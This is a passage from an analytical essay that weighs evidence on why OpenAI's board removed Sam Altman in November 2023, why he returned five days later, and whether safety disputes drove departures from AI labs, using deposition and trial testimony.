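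The choice of alternatives can also favour one side. Niall Ferguson would allow only options that people at the time considered and wrote down. Levy thinks this is too strict, because people don't record everything and some records disappear. He would also look at why people ignored an option. If nobody at Marram discussed a limited release because an engineer's proposal was lost, we need to change only a small detail to imagine that discussion. We need to change much more if nobody discussed it because everyone knew it would cost too much.

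*Hindsight bias* is harder to avoid. Levy cites substantial evidence that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Some now treat the end of the Cold War as overdetermined, although it once seemed highly improbable. When motives are mixed, the bias can make each one look sufficient by itself. An investigator who knows that Marram delayed may feel that either the bad tests or the servers alone would obviously have been enough. She would then raise both chances from 0.3 towards 0.9, mistake the reinforcing version for the redundant one, and conclude that neither motive had been necessary.

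Thinking through alternatives reduces this bias somewhat, but Tetlock became more pessimistic about how well experts reason about them. A vivid alternative can also seem more probable than it was, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture even though it makes the story less likely to be true. The investigator could give a colleague only the documents dated before 18 May, without saying what Marram decided, and ask how likely a delay was. She could then ask again with the test results changed, and with the servers on time. The colleague might still be wrong, but knowing the outcome would not bias his estimates.

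## Why did OpenAI's board remove Sam Altman in November 2023?

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his post as chairman the same day. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people, would benefit all of humanity.

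Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. Lawyers questioned most of the people involved under oath in 2025, and a jury heard many of them testify in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle whose account of the removal is right. The lawyers' questions also determined much of what the witnesses talked about. Musk's lawyers had an interest in showing that Altman had misled his board and neglected safety, while OpenAI's had an interest in making the directors look careless or partisan.

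### The year before the vote

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She is not a neutral witness. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

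Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" before the vote. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". During 2023, Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd all left the board.

In April 2023, Altman emailed the directors to suggest that D'Angelo should step down because Quora's chatbot product, Poe, gave him a conflict of interest. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published Toner's sworn account of what followed. The directors had already agreed that close involvement with a company training its own competing models was an unacceptable conflict, but Poe only used other companies' models. Brockman then argued instead that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was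 causing difficulties inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had never tried to resolve the supposed problem and had complained only that Poe used models made by Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active.

Toner described other disputes. The directors discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in the company. Altman also proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board, but dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. When the board discussed adding an AI safety expert, he generally proposed people from commercial startups instead. Toner said Altman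 contributed significantly to a deadlock.

In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman and Sutskever discussed asking her to leave the board. Altman also reportedly reduced Sutskever's role at OpenAI that month.

That autumn, Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman to Toner, who called this a starting point for the removal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever then talked to all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He sent them a memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He thought the board should dismiss Altman, and he hid the discussions from Altman because he believed Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

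On 6 November, OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, at a developer conference. Eleven days later, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. Karen Hao describes this scene in *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives. According to a retelling of the book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), Altman responded by asking how he could help.

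### Five explanations

The board's announcement, published by OpenAI (2023), gave the reason that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. Other people have proposed different reasons, and there are five main explanations:

- The directors feared a particular product or the pace of development, which would be a safety concern in the narrow sense.
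- They no longer believed what Altman told them.
- Altman and Brockman were in conflict with other executives, and the board took the other executives' side.
- Altman and some of the directors were fighting over who would sit on the board.
- Directors sympathetic to effective altruism seized control for ideological reasons. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger.

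These explanations can overlap. If Altman misled the directors to get one of them off the board, he gave them a reason to distrust him and was also competing with them for control.

### Was the board afraid of a product?

Days after the removal, news reports linked it to Q*, an OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning that had supposedly alarmed some staff. But directors who feared a product or the pace of development would probably have tried to slow something down, and the announcement mentioned no delay. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. She already led research, product and safety, and the board said it expected a "seamless transition". Emmett Shear, whom the board chose two days later to replace her, denied that a specific disagreement over safety had led to the removal.

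An internal OpenAI memo is weak evidence that safety played no part in the decision. On 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and called it a breakdown in communication. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed the full text. Lightcap had no vote and wrote that the announcement had surprised everyone, so he was passing on what he had gathered from talking to the board. He also had to reassure employees, customers and Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, so he would have wanted to deny a safety problem whether or not there was one.

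### What the WilmerHale review adds

After Altman returned, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate the removal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. OpenAI's summary, published the following March, attributed the removal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

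WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. This is probably the best evidence that distrust of Altman motivated the directors. By March 2024, OpenAI was expressing full confidence in Altman and would have found it convenient to report that the directors had hidden their real motive, yet it acknowledged that they had been honest. The finding shows that the directors believed Altman had misled them, but not whether he had.

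The denial that product safety was a motive deserves less weight because it benefited OpenAI, which was selling its products to the public. The denial is still consistent with how the directors behaved.

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because he had long known Altman and Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. She recalled that Taylor may have raised this concern himself. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question either director's independence.

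Outsiders can't compare the summary with a full report. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had never released a written report, although many employees and executives had expected it to. Altman recalled that directors who joined later received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this. OpenAI's announcement mentions several briefings to the special committee but no report, so it isn't clear that a full report exists.

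### Complaints about honesty that concerned safety

In her deposition, McCauley confirmed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

1. Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
2. He said that an internal safety board, which reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
3. He didn't disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that review.
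4. He didn't tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
5. He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
6. He falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need review by the safety board.

Four of the six incidents involve safety, but this proportion may not reflect how much safety mattered to McCauley, because a lawyer read out the incidents one at a time and she mostly just agreed. At least one account of the trial, a report on Sarkariforms, also muddles the incidents by combining those involving India and GPT-4 Turbo, which McCauley's deposition treats separately.

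The GPT-4 Turbo incident shows how little the directors had checked. McCauley said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". The screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever put them in a section of his memo that accused Altman of lying to her about the opinion of Jason Kwon, whom Sutskever took to be the general counsel. Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. When lawyers asked Sutskever in 2025 whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He also didn't know whether the model had gone through review.

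Murati has since given a first-hand account at the trial. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe him. The accusation has better support now than it had when the directors voted. But explaining their votes requires knowing what they believed in November 2023, and they seem to have believed the accusation.

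None of these six complaints was about a model being dangerous. A director could think GPT-4 Turbo harmless and still object to a false statement about whether it needed review. WilmerHale's denial is therefore compatible with a safety concern in the broad sense. But the denial would be misleading if a director had told the investigators that she feared what an unreviewed model might do. It is also unclear whether "did not arise out of" means that product concerns played no part in the decision or only that they were not the main reason for it.

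The furniture-company test does not show whether the directors had such a concern, because a furniture maker's directors might also dismiss a chief executive who falsely said that a sofa had passed its fire test, owned a fund without telling them, or misreported a director's views.

There is some direct evidence that AI mattered to the directors. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who wrote in the New Yorker in April 2026 that some directors took Sutskever's memos as proof that Altman, whose role put him in charge of "the future of humanity", could not be trusted. Toner also thought that D'Angelo took his duties more seriously after he saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, because the technology seemed to be advancing. A broad concern about safety therefore probably contributed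 to Altman's removal, but it is much harder to say whether the directors would have kept him without it.

### Sutskever's memos and the quarrels among executives

Accounts of the memos' length differ. In the deposition, Musk's lawyer described the memo about Altman as 52 pages long, while the New Yorker described a file of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled. Sutskever also sent the directors a memo criticizing Brockman, so the larger figure may cover both. That would make the Brockman memo about 18 pages, but nobody has confirmed this.

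The memo about Altman is strong evidence of what Sutskever thought, because he wrote it before the vote for a few people he wanted to persuade. It is weaker evidence of what Altman did. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also relied on Murati for a claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. The memo suggested several people the directors might talk to, but he did not know whether the directors had contacted them. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

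The directors also had evidence of their own, so their agreement about Altman counts for more than it would if they had only read this memo, which would make them little more than one witness. McCauley knew whether she had said that Toner should leave, and Toner had dealt with Altman directly over D'Angelo's position. Hao describes an even earlier complaint, from some researchers who worked with Dario Amodei. After OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, they believed that Microsoft had received more access to the company's technology than Altman had told them. Amodei later left to co-found Anthropic, so his group has its own quarrel with Altman, but its complaint did not depend on Murati.

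Sutskever's distrust is hard to separate from his conflicts at work. The memo accused Altman of undermining him and of pitting him against Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher. When a lawyer asked what the lie had been, Sutskever said that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. Someone less personally involved might have called that bad management. But Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal since at least November 2022, so the reduction in his own role in October 2023 can't have given him the idea, though it may have made him more determined.

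Executive conflict could help explain why the board also removed Brockman as chairman, which the stated reason for firing Altman does not. The board didn't accuse Brockman of anything, and it wanted him to stay on as president. It may have been acting on Sutskever's complaints about him, or it may simply have wanted a chairman who wasn't Altman's close ally.

Murati's behaviour suggests that she was not plotting against Altman. She testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", and that by the autumn of 2023 he was "not always" candid with her. But she also said she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she accused Musk of "creating chaos" among executives, while the Khaleej Times reports that she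 meant Altman. The Khaleej Times version is more plausible, because Musk left the board in 2018, about when Murati joined the leadership team.

### Who would control the board?

Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Sutskever had been waiting until "the board dynamics would allow" the removal. Sutskever confirmed this under oath. Hagey also wrote that he had expected employees to cheer, but he said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

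The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd from the board helped make Altman's removal possible. The board had nine members before they left, so a majority required five votes. Afterward, four were enough. The departures help explain why the removal happened in 2023 rather than 2022, though they were not the motive for it. They also reduce the need to look for a shocking event in November, such as a research breakthrough.

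The directors may have hurried because the board could have changed again. If Toner had left without a replacement, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have been a majority of the remaining five. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, they would have been three of six and could not have removed him. No director is known to have made this calculation, but all four knew that Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo and that the board was looking for new members.

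The threat to Toner's seat gave her a personal reason to want Altman removed. It also gave her colleagues a reason to distrust him, if they believed McCauley's account, so the contest for control is hard to test as a separate explanation. Self-protection is unlikely to have been Toner's only motive, because her complaints went back to the launch of ChatGPT, well before anyone is known to have talked of removing her. At the trial, she said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". She may have been defending the board's duty, her own influence or both.

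The same history helps explain why the directors chose dismissal instead of a reprimand. Toner had tried a milder remedy in April, when she asked Altman to talk to D'Angelo, and she believed he had not done so honestly. Sutskever expected Altman to suppress any discussion of the problem. People who thought this would have seen an open investigation as a warning to him. WilmerHale found that the board acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

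### Was it an effective-altruist coup?

At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about connections that could suggest an ideological plot. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes. Holden Karnofsky, also associated with it, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. Toner's paper had praised Anthropic, and the board briefly discussed a merger with the company the weekend after it removed Altman.

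These connections would have existed even if they had nothing to do with the vote, so they are very weak evidence of a plot. The merger talks are somewhat better evidence, but the directors may only have been looking for new leadership after the removal had gone badly. A message from before 17 November that proposed giving OpenAI to Anthropic would be much stronger evidence, but none has become public.

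Sutskever's behaviour is strong evidence against the theory that Toner planned an ideological takeover. She would have needed his vote for something he did not want. He had seldom dealt with her or McCauley in 2023. He thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point supported asking her to leave. He was also very unhappy about the merger proposal.

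A weaker version is more plausible. Toner's and McCauley's views about the dangers of AI could have made them less willing to tolerate dishonesty from someone in Altman's position. That would be a safety concern in the broad sense, and a director could have it without belonging to any movement.

### Altman's account

Altman denies that he was dishonest. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said at the trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said there had been "misunderstandings" and criticized how the board had handled his removal.

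Altman knew his own intentions better than the directors did, but he also had a strong reason to deny deceiving them. Some of the complaints have innocent explanations. A chief executive may make conflicting promises to two managers because he wants to please both or hasn't made up his mind. He may forget what a lawyer told him. He may also think a research demonstration doesn't need the board's attention, and the company might have seen ChatGPT that way before anyone knew how popular it would be. The directors could have asked him about these things but didn't.

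So many complaints are harder to explain this way. McCauley, Murati, Toner and Sutskever each described times when Altman had misled them or their colleagues, and only some of their stories came from the same source. McCauley spoke of a "culture of lying" at OpenAI. All four later left the company or its board, and Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies of their own, so they may interpret his motives harshly. Even so, Sutskever would have had reason to soften his account, because when he testified he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

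Altman's defense is mainly about whether the directors were right to distrust him. Even if every incident had been a misunderstanding, their mistaken distrust could still have been the reason they removed him.

| Evidence | What it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The board's statement about candour | Loss of trust | Moderate: the directors made it at once, but it is vague |
| Lightcap's memo | No safety motive | Weak: he was not a voter and had to reassure people |
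| No announced slowdown, and Murati's appointment | No fear of a product | Moderate |
| WilmerHale's finding that the statement was accurate | Loss of trust | Strong: it did not suit OpenAI |
| McCauley's six incidents | Loss of trust, partly over safety procedures | Moderate: she was under oath, but a lawyer chose the list |
| Sutskever's memo about Altman | Loss of trust and executive conflict | Strong for his own motives, weak for what Altman did |
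| Attempts to change the board | A contest for control, and loss of trust | Moderate |
| Toner's links to Open Philanthropy | An ideological coup | Very weak |
| Sutskever's support for Toner's removal, and his opposition to a merger | No ideological coup | Strong |
| Altman's denial | Mistaken distrust | Moderate on his intentions, weak on the directors' motives |

### Four votes

Whether each of the four votes was necessary depends on the voting rule. OpenAI's bylaws reportedly let a majority of the directors, four of the six, remove a board member by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting. If the same rule applied to dismissing a chief executive, any one of the four could have prevented the decision. But if the four held a meeting at which a majority of those present was enough, three votes would have been sufficient. Written consent seems more likely, because the directors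 acted without warning Altman.

On that assumption, any motive that decided even one director's vote was a but-for cause of the removal, as with the four-vote majority at Marram. If Sutskever would have voted no without his conflicts at work, then Altman lost his job because of those conflicts. Altman may also have lost it because of McCauley's anger at being misquoted. Sutskever's memo probably influenced the other three directors too, so without his motives the board might have lacked both his vote and its case against Altman.

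Sutskever probably acted on a sincere belief that Altman was dishonest, which their conflicts at work had strengthened. Money is an unlikely motive, because the removal put his vested OpenAI shares at risk, and a text from Lightcap implies they were worth about $4 billion at the time. The risk is weaker evidence of his sincerity, however, because he apparently hadn't noticed it. He testified that on the day after the vote he was not worried about losing the shares, and he had not foreseen the employees' revolt.

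Toner probably acted because she distrusted Altman and believed he was making it impossible for the board to supervise him. The technology likely mattered to her too. According to Sutskever, when executives warned after the removal that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, she replied that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. This suggests she cared more about the mission than about the company's survival. The possibility of losing her board seat may also have influenced her.

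McCauley's motives were probably similar, although she also had the grievance that Altman had allegedly misquoted her. She agreed under oath that the safety-review incidents were factors, which is the clearest sworn evidence that they influenced someone's vote. Her testimony does not show that she would have voted differently without them.

The least is known about D'Angelo. He probably asked for the screenshots, and he had reason to resent Altman's attempt to remove him. He also had a commercial interest in Poe, though nothing suggests it influenced his vote. He stayed on the board after Altman returned, so either he could tolerate working with Altman under new arrangements or he thought someone from the old board needed to remain.

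Private messages among the four directors from October and early November 2023 would help most, especially any about keeping Altman under closer supervision. Kwon's account of what he told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo would show whether one of the most serious accusations was true. The Brockman memo might explain why the board removed its chairman without giving a reason. Sutskever's lawyers have a copy, but they had not given it to Musk's lawyers by the time of Sutskever's deposition.

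## Why was Altman reinstated within five days?

The decision to reinstate Altman was separate from the decision to remove him, and most of the people who pushed for his return had not seen the evidence against him. Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats, so the decision fell to the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. If decisions still needed a majority, three of those four had to agree to bring him back.

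### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that night. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, reports that she warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news on Friday. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. By Friday night, Brockman, Pachocki and several other researchers had resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

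The board said very little in its own defense. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, and the directors were still reluctant to give reasons. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner accused a company lawyer of trying to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

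The dismissal also threatened employees' chance to sell their shares for cash. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal had been in its final stages. Thrive paused it within hours and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

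On Saturday, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion.

The directors were meanwhile looking for a new chief executive, which led to brief merger talks with Anthropic. Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* reported that they raised a merger while trying to persuade Dario Amodei to replace Altman. Amodei declined both, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. He remembered that Anthropic's leaders sounded excited on a call and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was. Toner publicly disputed this and denied arranging the call,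 Marketing AI Institute reported. Sutskever said that "practical obstacles" ended the talks, but he didn't know what they were. Microsoft may have been one, since its 2019 investment had given it an effective veto over any merger.

The directors were also negotiating with Altman. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field describes 78 text messages between Altman and Murati from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. The board instead announced that it "firmly stands by its decision" and replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear. In his first public statement, Shear (2023) promised to hire an independent investigator and said the board had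 handled the removal very badly. That night, Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and his team.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever had signed too, but the other three directors were holding out.

On Tuesday, Altman texted Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. GeekWire later reported from the unredacted messages that Nadella had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon. But Larry Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky". Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and The American Bazaar reports that the board initially chose none of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft had proposed. The messages and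 the testimony come from interested parties, since Musk's lawyers selected the messages to show Microsoft's influence and Nadella was defending a company they were suing.

OpenAI announced an agreement late that night. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Summers and Bret Taylor joined him. The departing directors had insisted on an investigation, which became the WilmerHale review.

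### Why Murati and Sutskever changed sides

Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, yet she was the first to sign the employees' letter. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her complaints had influenced the board.

Murati's own explanation is that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as the Khaleej Times quoted her testimony. Her messages, written long before she had to explain herself to a jury, support this. On Monday, she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI). The messages don't rule out that she wanted to be on the winning side, since Nadella was Altman's most powerful ally. But Murati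 may never have supported the dismissal. She testified that her complaints were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to stay.

Sutskever wanted Altman gone, but he testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). He could have signed it without changing his mind about Altman, if his first choice was OpenAI without Altman, his second was OpenAI with him, and his last was no OpenAI. He hadn't foreseen the staff revolt, so on Friday he had little reason to think the dismissal would endanger the company, but by Monday he had reason to think so. Toner thought that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission, but Sutskever testified that his own answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

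Sutskever may have had other motives for his reversal. Altman's return would also end any prospect of the merger Sutskever disliked and protect Sutskever's shares. He testified that he wasn't worried about the shares on Saturday, but he might have been by Monday. At the trial, he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. That stake gives him a reason to describe his reversal in a way that doesn't hurt the company.

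Sutskever's switch mattered mainly as a signal, because the other three directors were still a majority without him. Murati told Scott that the board seemed close to resigning, and cited as evidence that "Ilya signed our petition".

### Why the other directors gave way

During the overnight exchange, Murati told Altman that sending the employees' letter "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". She was summarizing their views in the middle of a crisis, but her account fits their refusal to give in on Sunday and Monday.

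Microsoft's offer may have weakened the directors' reason for refusing to reinstate Altman. If they held out, he might soon be running a laboratory inside Microsoft with most of OpenAI's staff and no nonprofit board above him. Even a director who would rather see OpenAI collapse than leave him in charge of powerful AI would then gain little by resisting. This is an inference from the directors' situation, and confirming it would require their private messages with one another.

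Altman also made concessions. He agreed to stay off the board, to keep D'Angelo on it and to be investigated by it. He called the arrangement "bullshit" in a text to Microsoft's executives but added that he wanted "to save this". His concessions help explain why the two sides reached a deal on Tuesday rather than Sunday.

### What did the employees want?

The employees complained that the board had "never provided any evidence" for its allegations, according to Newsio (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes their letter, in which they said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. Signing therefore required much less of employees than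 quitting, and the letter doesn't show how many would have left.

Five motives could have led someone to sign, and most employees probably had more than one. Only 23 people didn't sign, so comparing them with the signatories would reveal little, and other evidence could be more useful.

| Motive | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Loyalty to Altman | Resigning before anyone had offered a job, or refusing to work for any other chief executive |
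| Money | People with many shares to sell signed sooner than similar colleagues with few |
| Fear of collapse | Private messages about losing customers or colleagues, and willingness to accept another capable leader |
| Belief in the mission | Asking to see the allegations, and reluctance to move to Microsoft |
| Peer pressure | Signing after most of one's team had, while expressing doubts in private |

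Friday's resignations are the best evidence of loyalty, or at least of anger at the board, because they came before Microsoft had made its offer, but only a handful of researchers resigned that day.

Money must have mattered to many employees. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If employees had sold all of it in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million, though the real amounts would have been unequal and other shareholders could sell too. This financial motive is hard to separate from fear that the company would collapse, since a collapse would have made everyone's shares nearly worthless.

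Some direct evidence of peer pressure comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who didn't sign the letter. According to thezvi, he said there was pressure to sign. He agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter didn't call for the new board to be independent. The published letter does ask for two "lead independent directors", so he may have meant independent of Altman.

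The evidence on whether the mission motivated the employees is mixed. They accused the board of undermining it and objected to the suggestion that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with it. But they also threatened to join a company that had no such mission. Some may have thought joining it was the only way to continue the work.

The order in which people signed, matched with their shareholdings, would probably help most. Fung counted more than 500 signatures in an early report. The roughly 240 people who signed later knew that most of their colleagues already had, so peer pressure is more likely to have affected them.

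### Three counterfactuals

If the board had published Sutskever's memo about Altman on Friday, employees could not have complained that they had seen no evidence, and some would probably have hesitated to sign the employee letter. But much of the memo was second-hand, and Altman could have disputed it. Publication would also have revealed Murati as the main source. Many employees might have accepted the dismissal if she had stood by the screenshots she had supplied, but the board would have looked worse if she had distanced herself from them.

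Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence well and still signed the letter, which suggests that publishing it might not have been enough. However, both said they feared the company would fall apart, which depended on what employees who hadn't seen the evidence would do. Fewer people would probably have signed if it had been published, but Altman might still have returned.

Altman would probably have returned even if Thrive had never planned to buy shares. Employees would still have owned stock that a collapse could ruin, and they would still have had their other reasons to sign. If a fifth of the signatories had stayed out (a figure chosen for illustration), about 600 of the 770 employees would still have been threatening to leave. If employees had owned no stock at all, the result would be much harder to predict.

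It is hardest to judge what would have happened if Microsoft had offered nobody a job. Employees would almost certainly still have revolted, because they were threatening to resign before Nadella made his public offer. They also had other options. Fortune (2023) reports that the head of Salesforce was inviting them to send him their CVs. But Microsoft could take everyone at once, which made a mass departure easier to organize and the threat more believable. Without that offer, employees might have scattered among several companies, and the directors would have had more reason to hold out. Microsoft would still have had influence as OpenAI's cloud provider and largest investor. Altman might well have returned eventually, but a deal by Tuesday would have been much less likely.

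### Does the reversal show that the removal was a mistake?

The directors would have faced nearly as much pressure to reinstate Altman even if their reasons for dismissing him had been good. Employees who had not seen the evidence could not judge it, and Thrive and Microsoft had financial reasons to want stability whether or not Altman had been honest. His return therefore does not prove that the board had no good reason to dismiss him, although many people treated it as proof.

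Altman's reinstatement is only weak evidence that the board had bad reasons for firing him. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of reinstatement was 85% if the board's reasons were bad and 75% if they were good. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.13, so someone who initially thought good and bad reasons equally likely should raise the probability of bad reasons only from 50% to 53%. The ratio could be somewhat higher, because directors with overwhelming evidence might have published it and won over the staff. But they might also have kept quiet because of legal advice or to protect Murati.

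The reversal would be much stronger evidence if the directors had checked the accusations, found them false and then invited Altman back, but nobody has reported that they did. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the removal, but he may have regretted it because of its consequences. When a lawyer asked him in 2025 about the GPT-4 Turbo accusation, he said he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

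The reversal is better evidence that the directors planned the removal badly than of whether Altman had misled them. They hadn't secured Murati's support or prepared Microsoft, and at least Sutskever had misjudged the staff. They could have made these mistakes in either case.

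## Did disputes over safety cause the major departures from AI labs?

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to remove Altman. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's research with him on controlling future AI systems, resigned at the same time. Many people took both resignations as protests about safety. People have explained other departures the same way, including Elon Musk's from OpenAI in 2018, the exit of the group that later founded Anthropic, and a cluster of resignations in February 2026.

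What people do after leaving a lab often fits more than one motive. Someone might start a new lab and describe it as safer because they think their old one is reckless, or because they want to run a lab themselves. An investigator therefore learns little about motive from the new lab's existence, and should look for choices that the two motives would lead a founder to make differently.

| Choice | More likely if safety drove the exit | More likely if a wish to lead drove it |
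|---|---|---|
| Terms for staying | Stronger safety rules or outside oversight | A higher post, or a rival's removal |
| Complaints before leaving | The same dangers as in the public explanation | Credit, rank and control |
| Next job | Any post that allows work on the danger | Only a post at the top |
| Rules for a new company | Limits on the founder's own power | Few such limits |

None of these choices is decisive evidence of motive, because a person may want control out of fear of what others would do with powerful AI. Early choices are better evidence than later ones, since a founder's motives can change once investors and employees depend on the company.

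### Musk and the control of OpenAI

In February 2018, OpenAI announced that Musk would leave its board because Tesla's growing work on AI might create a conflict of interest. The conflict was real, since Musk had helped Tesla recruit Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI scientist, while on the board. But the conflict doesn't explain why he wanted to pursue advanced AI at Tesla instead of OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he presented himself at the trial in 2026 as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

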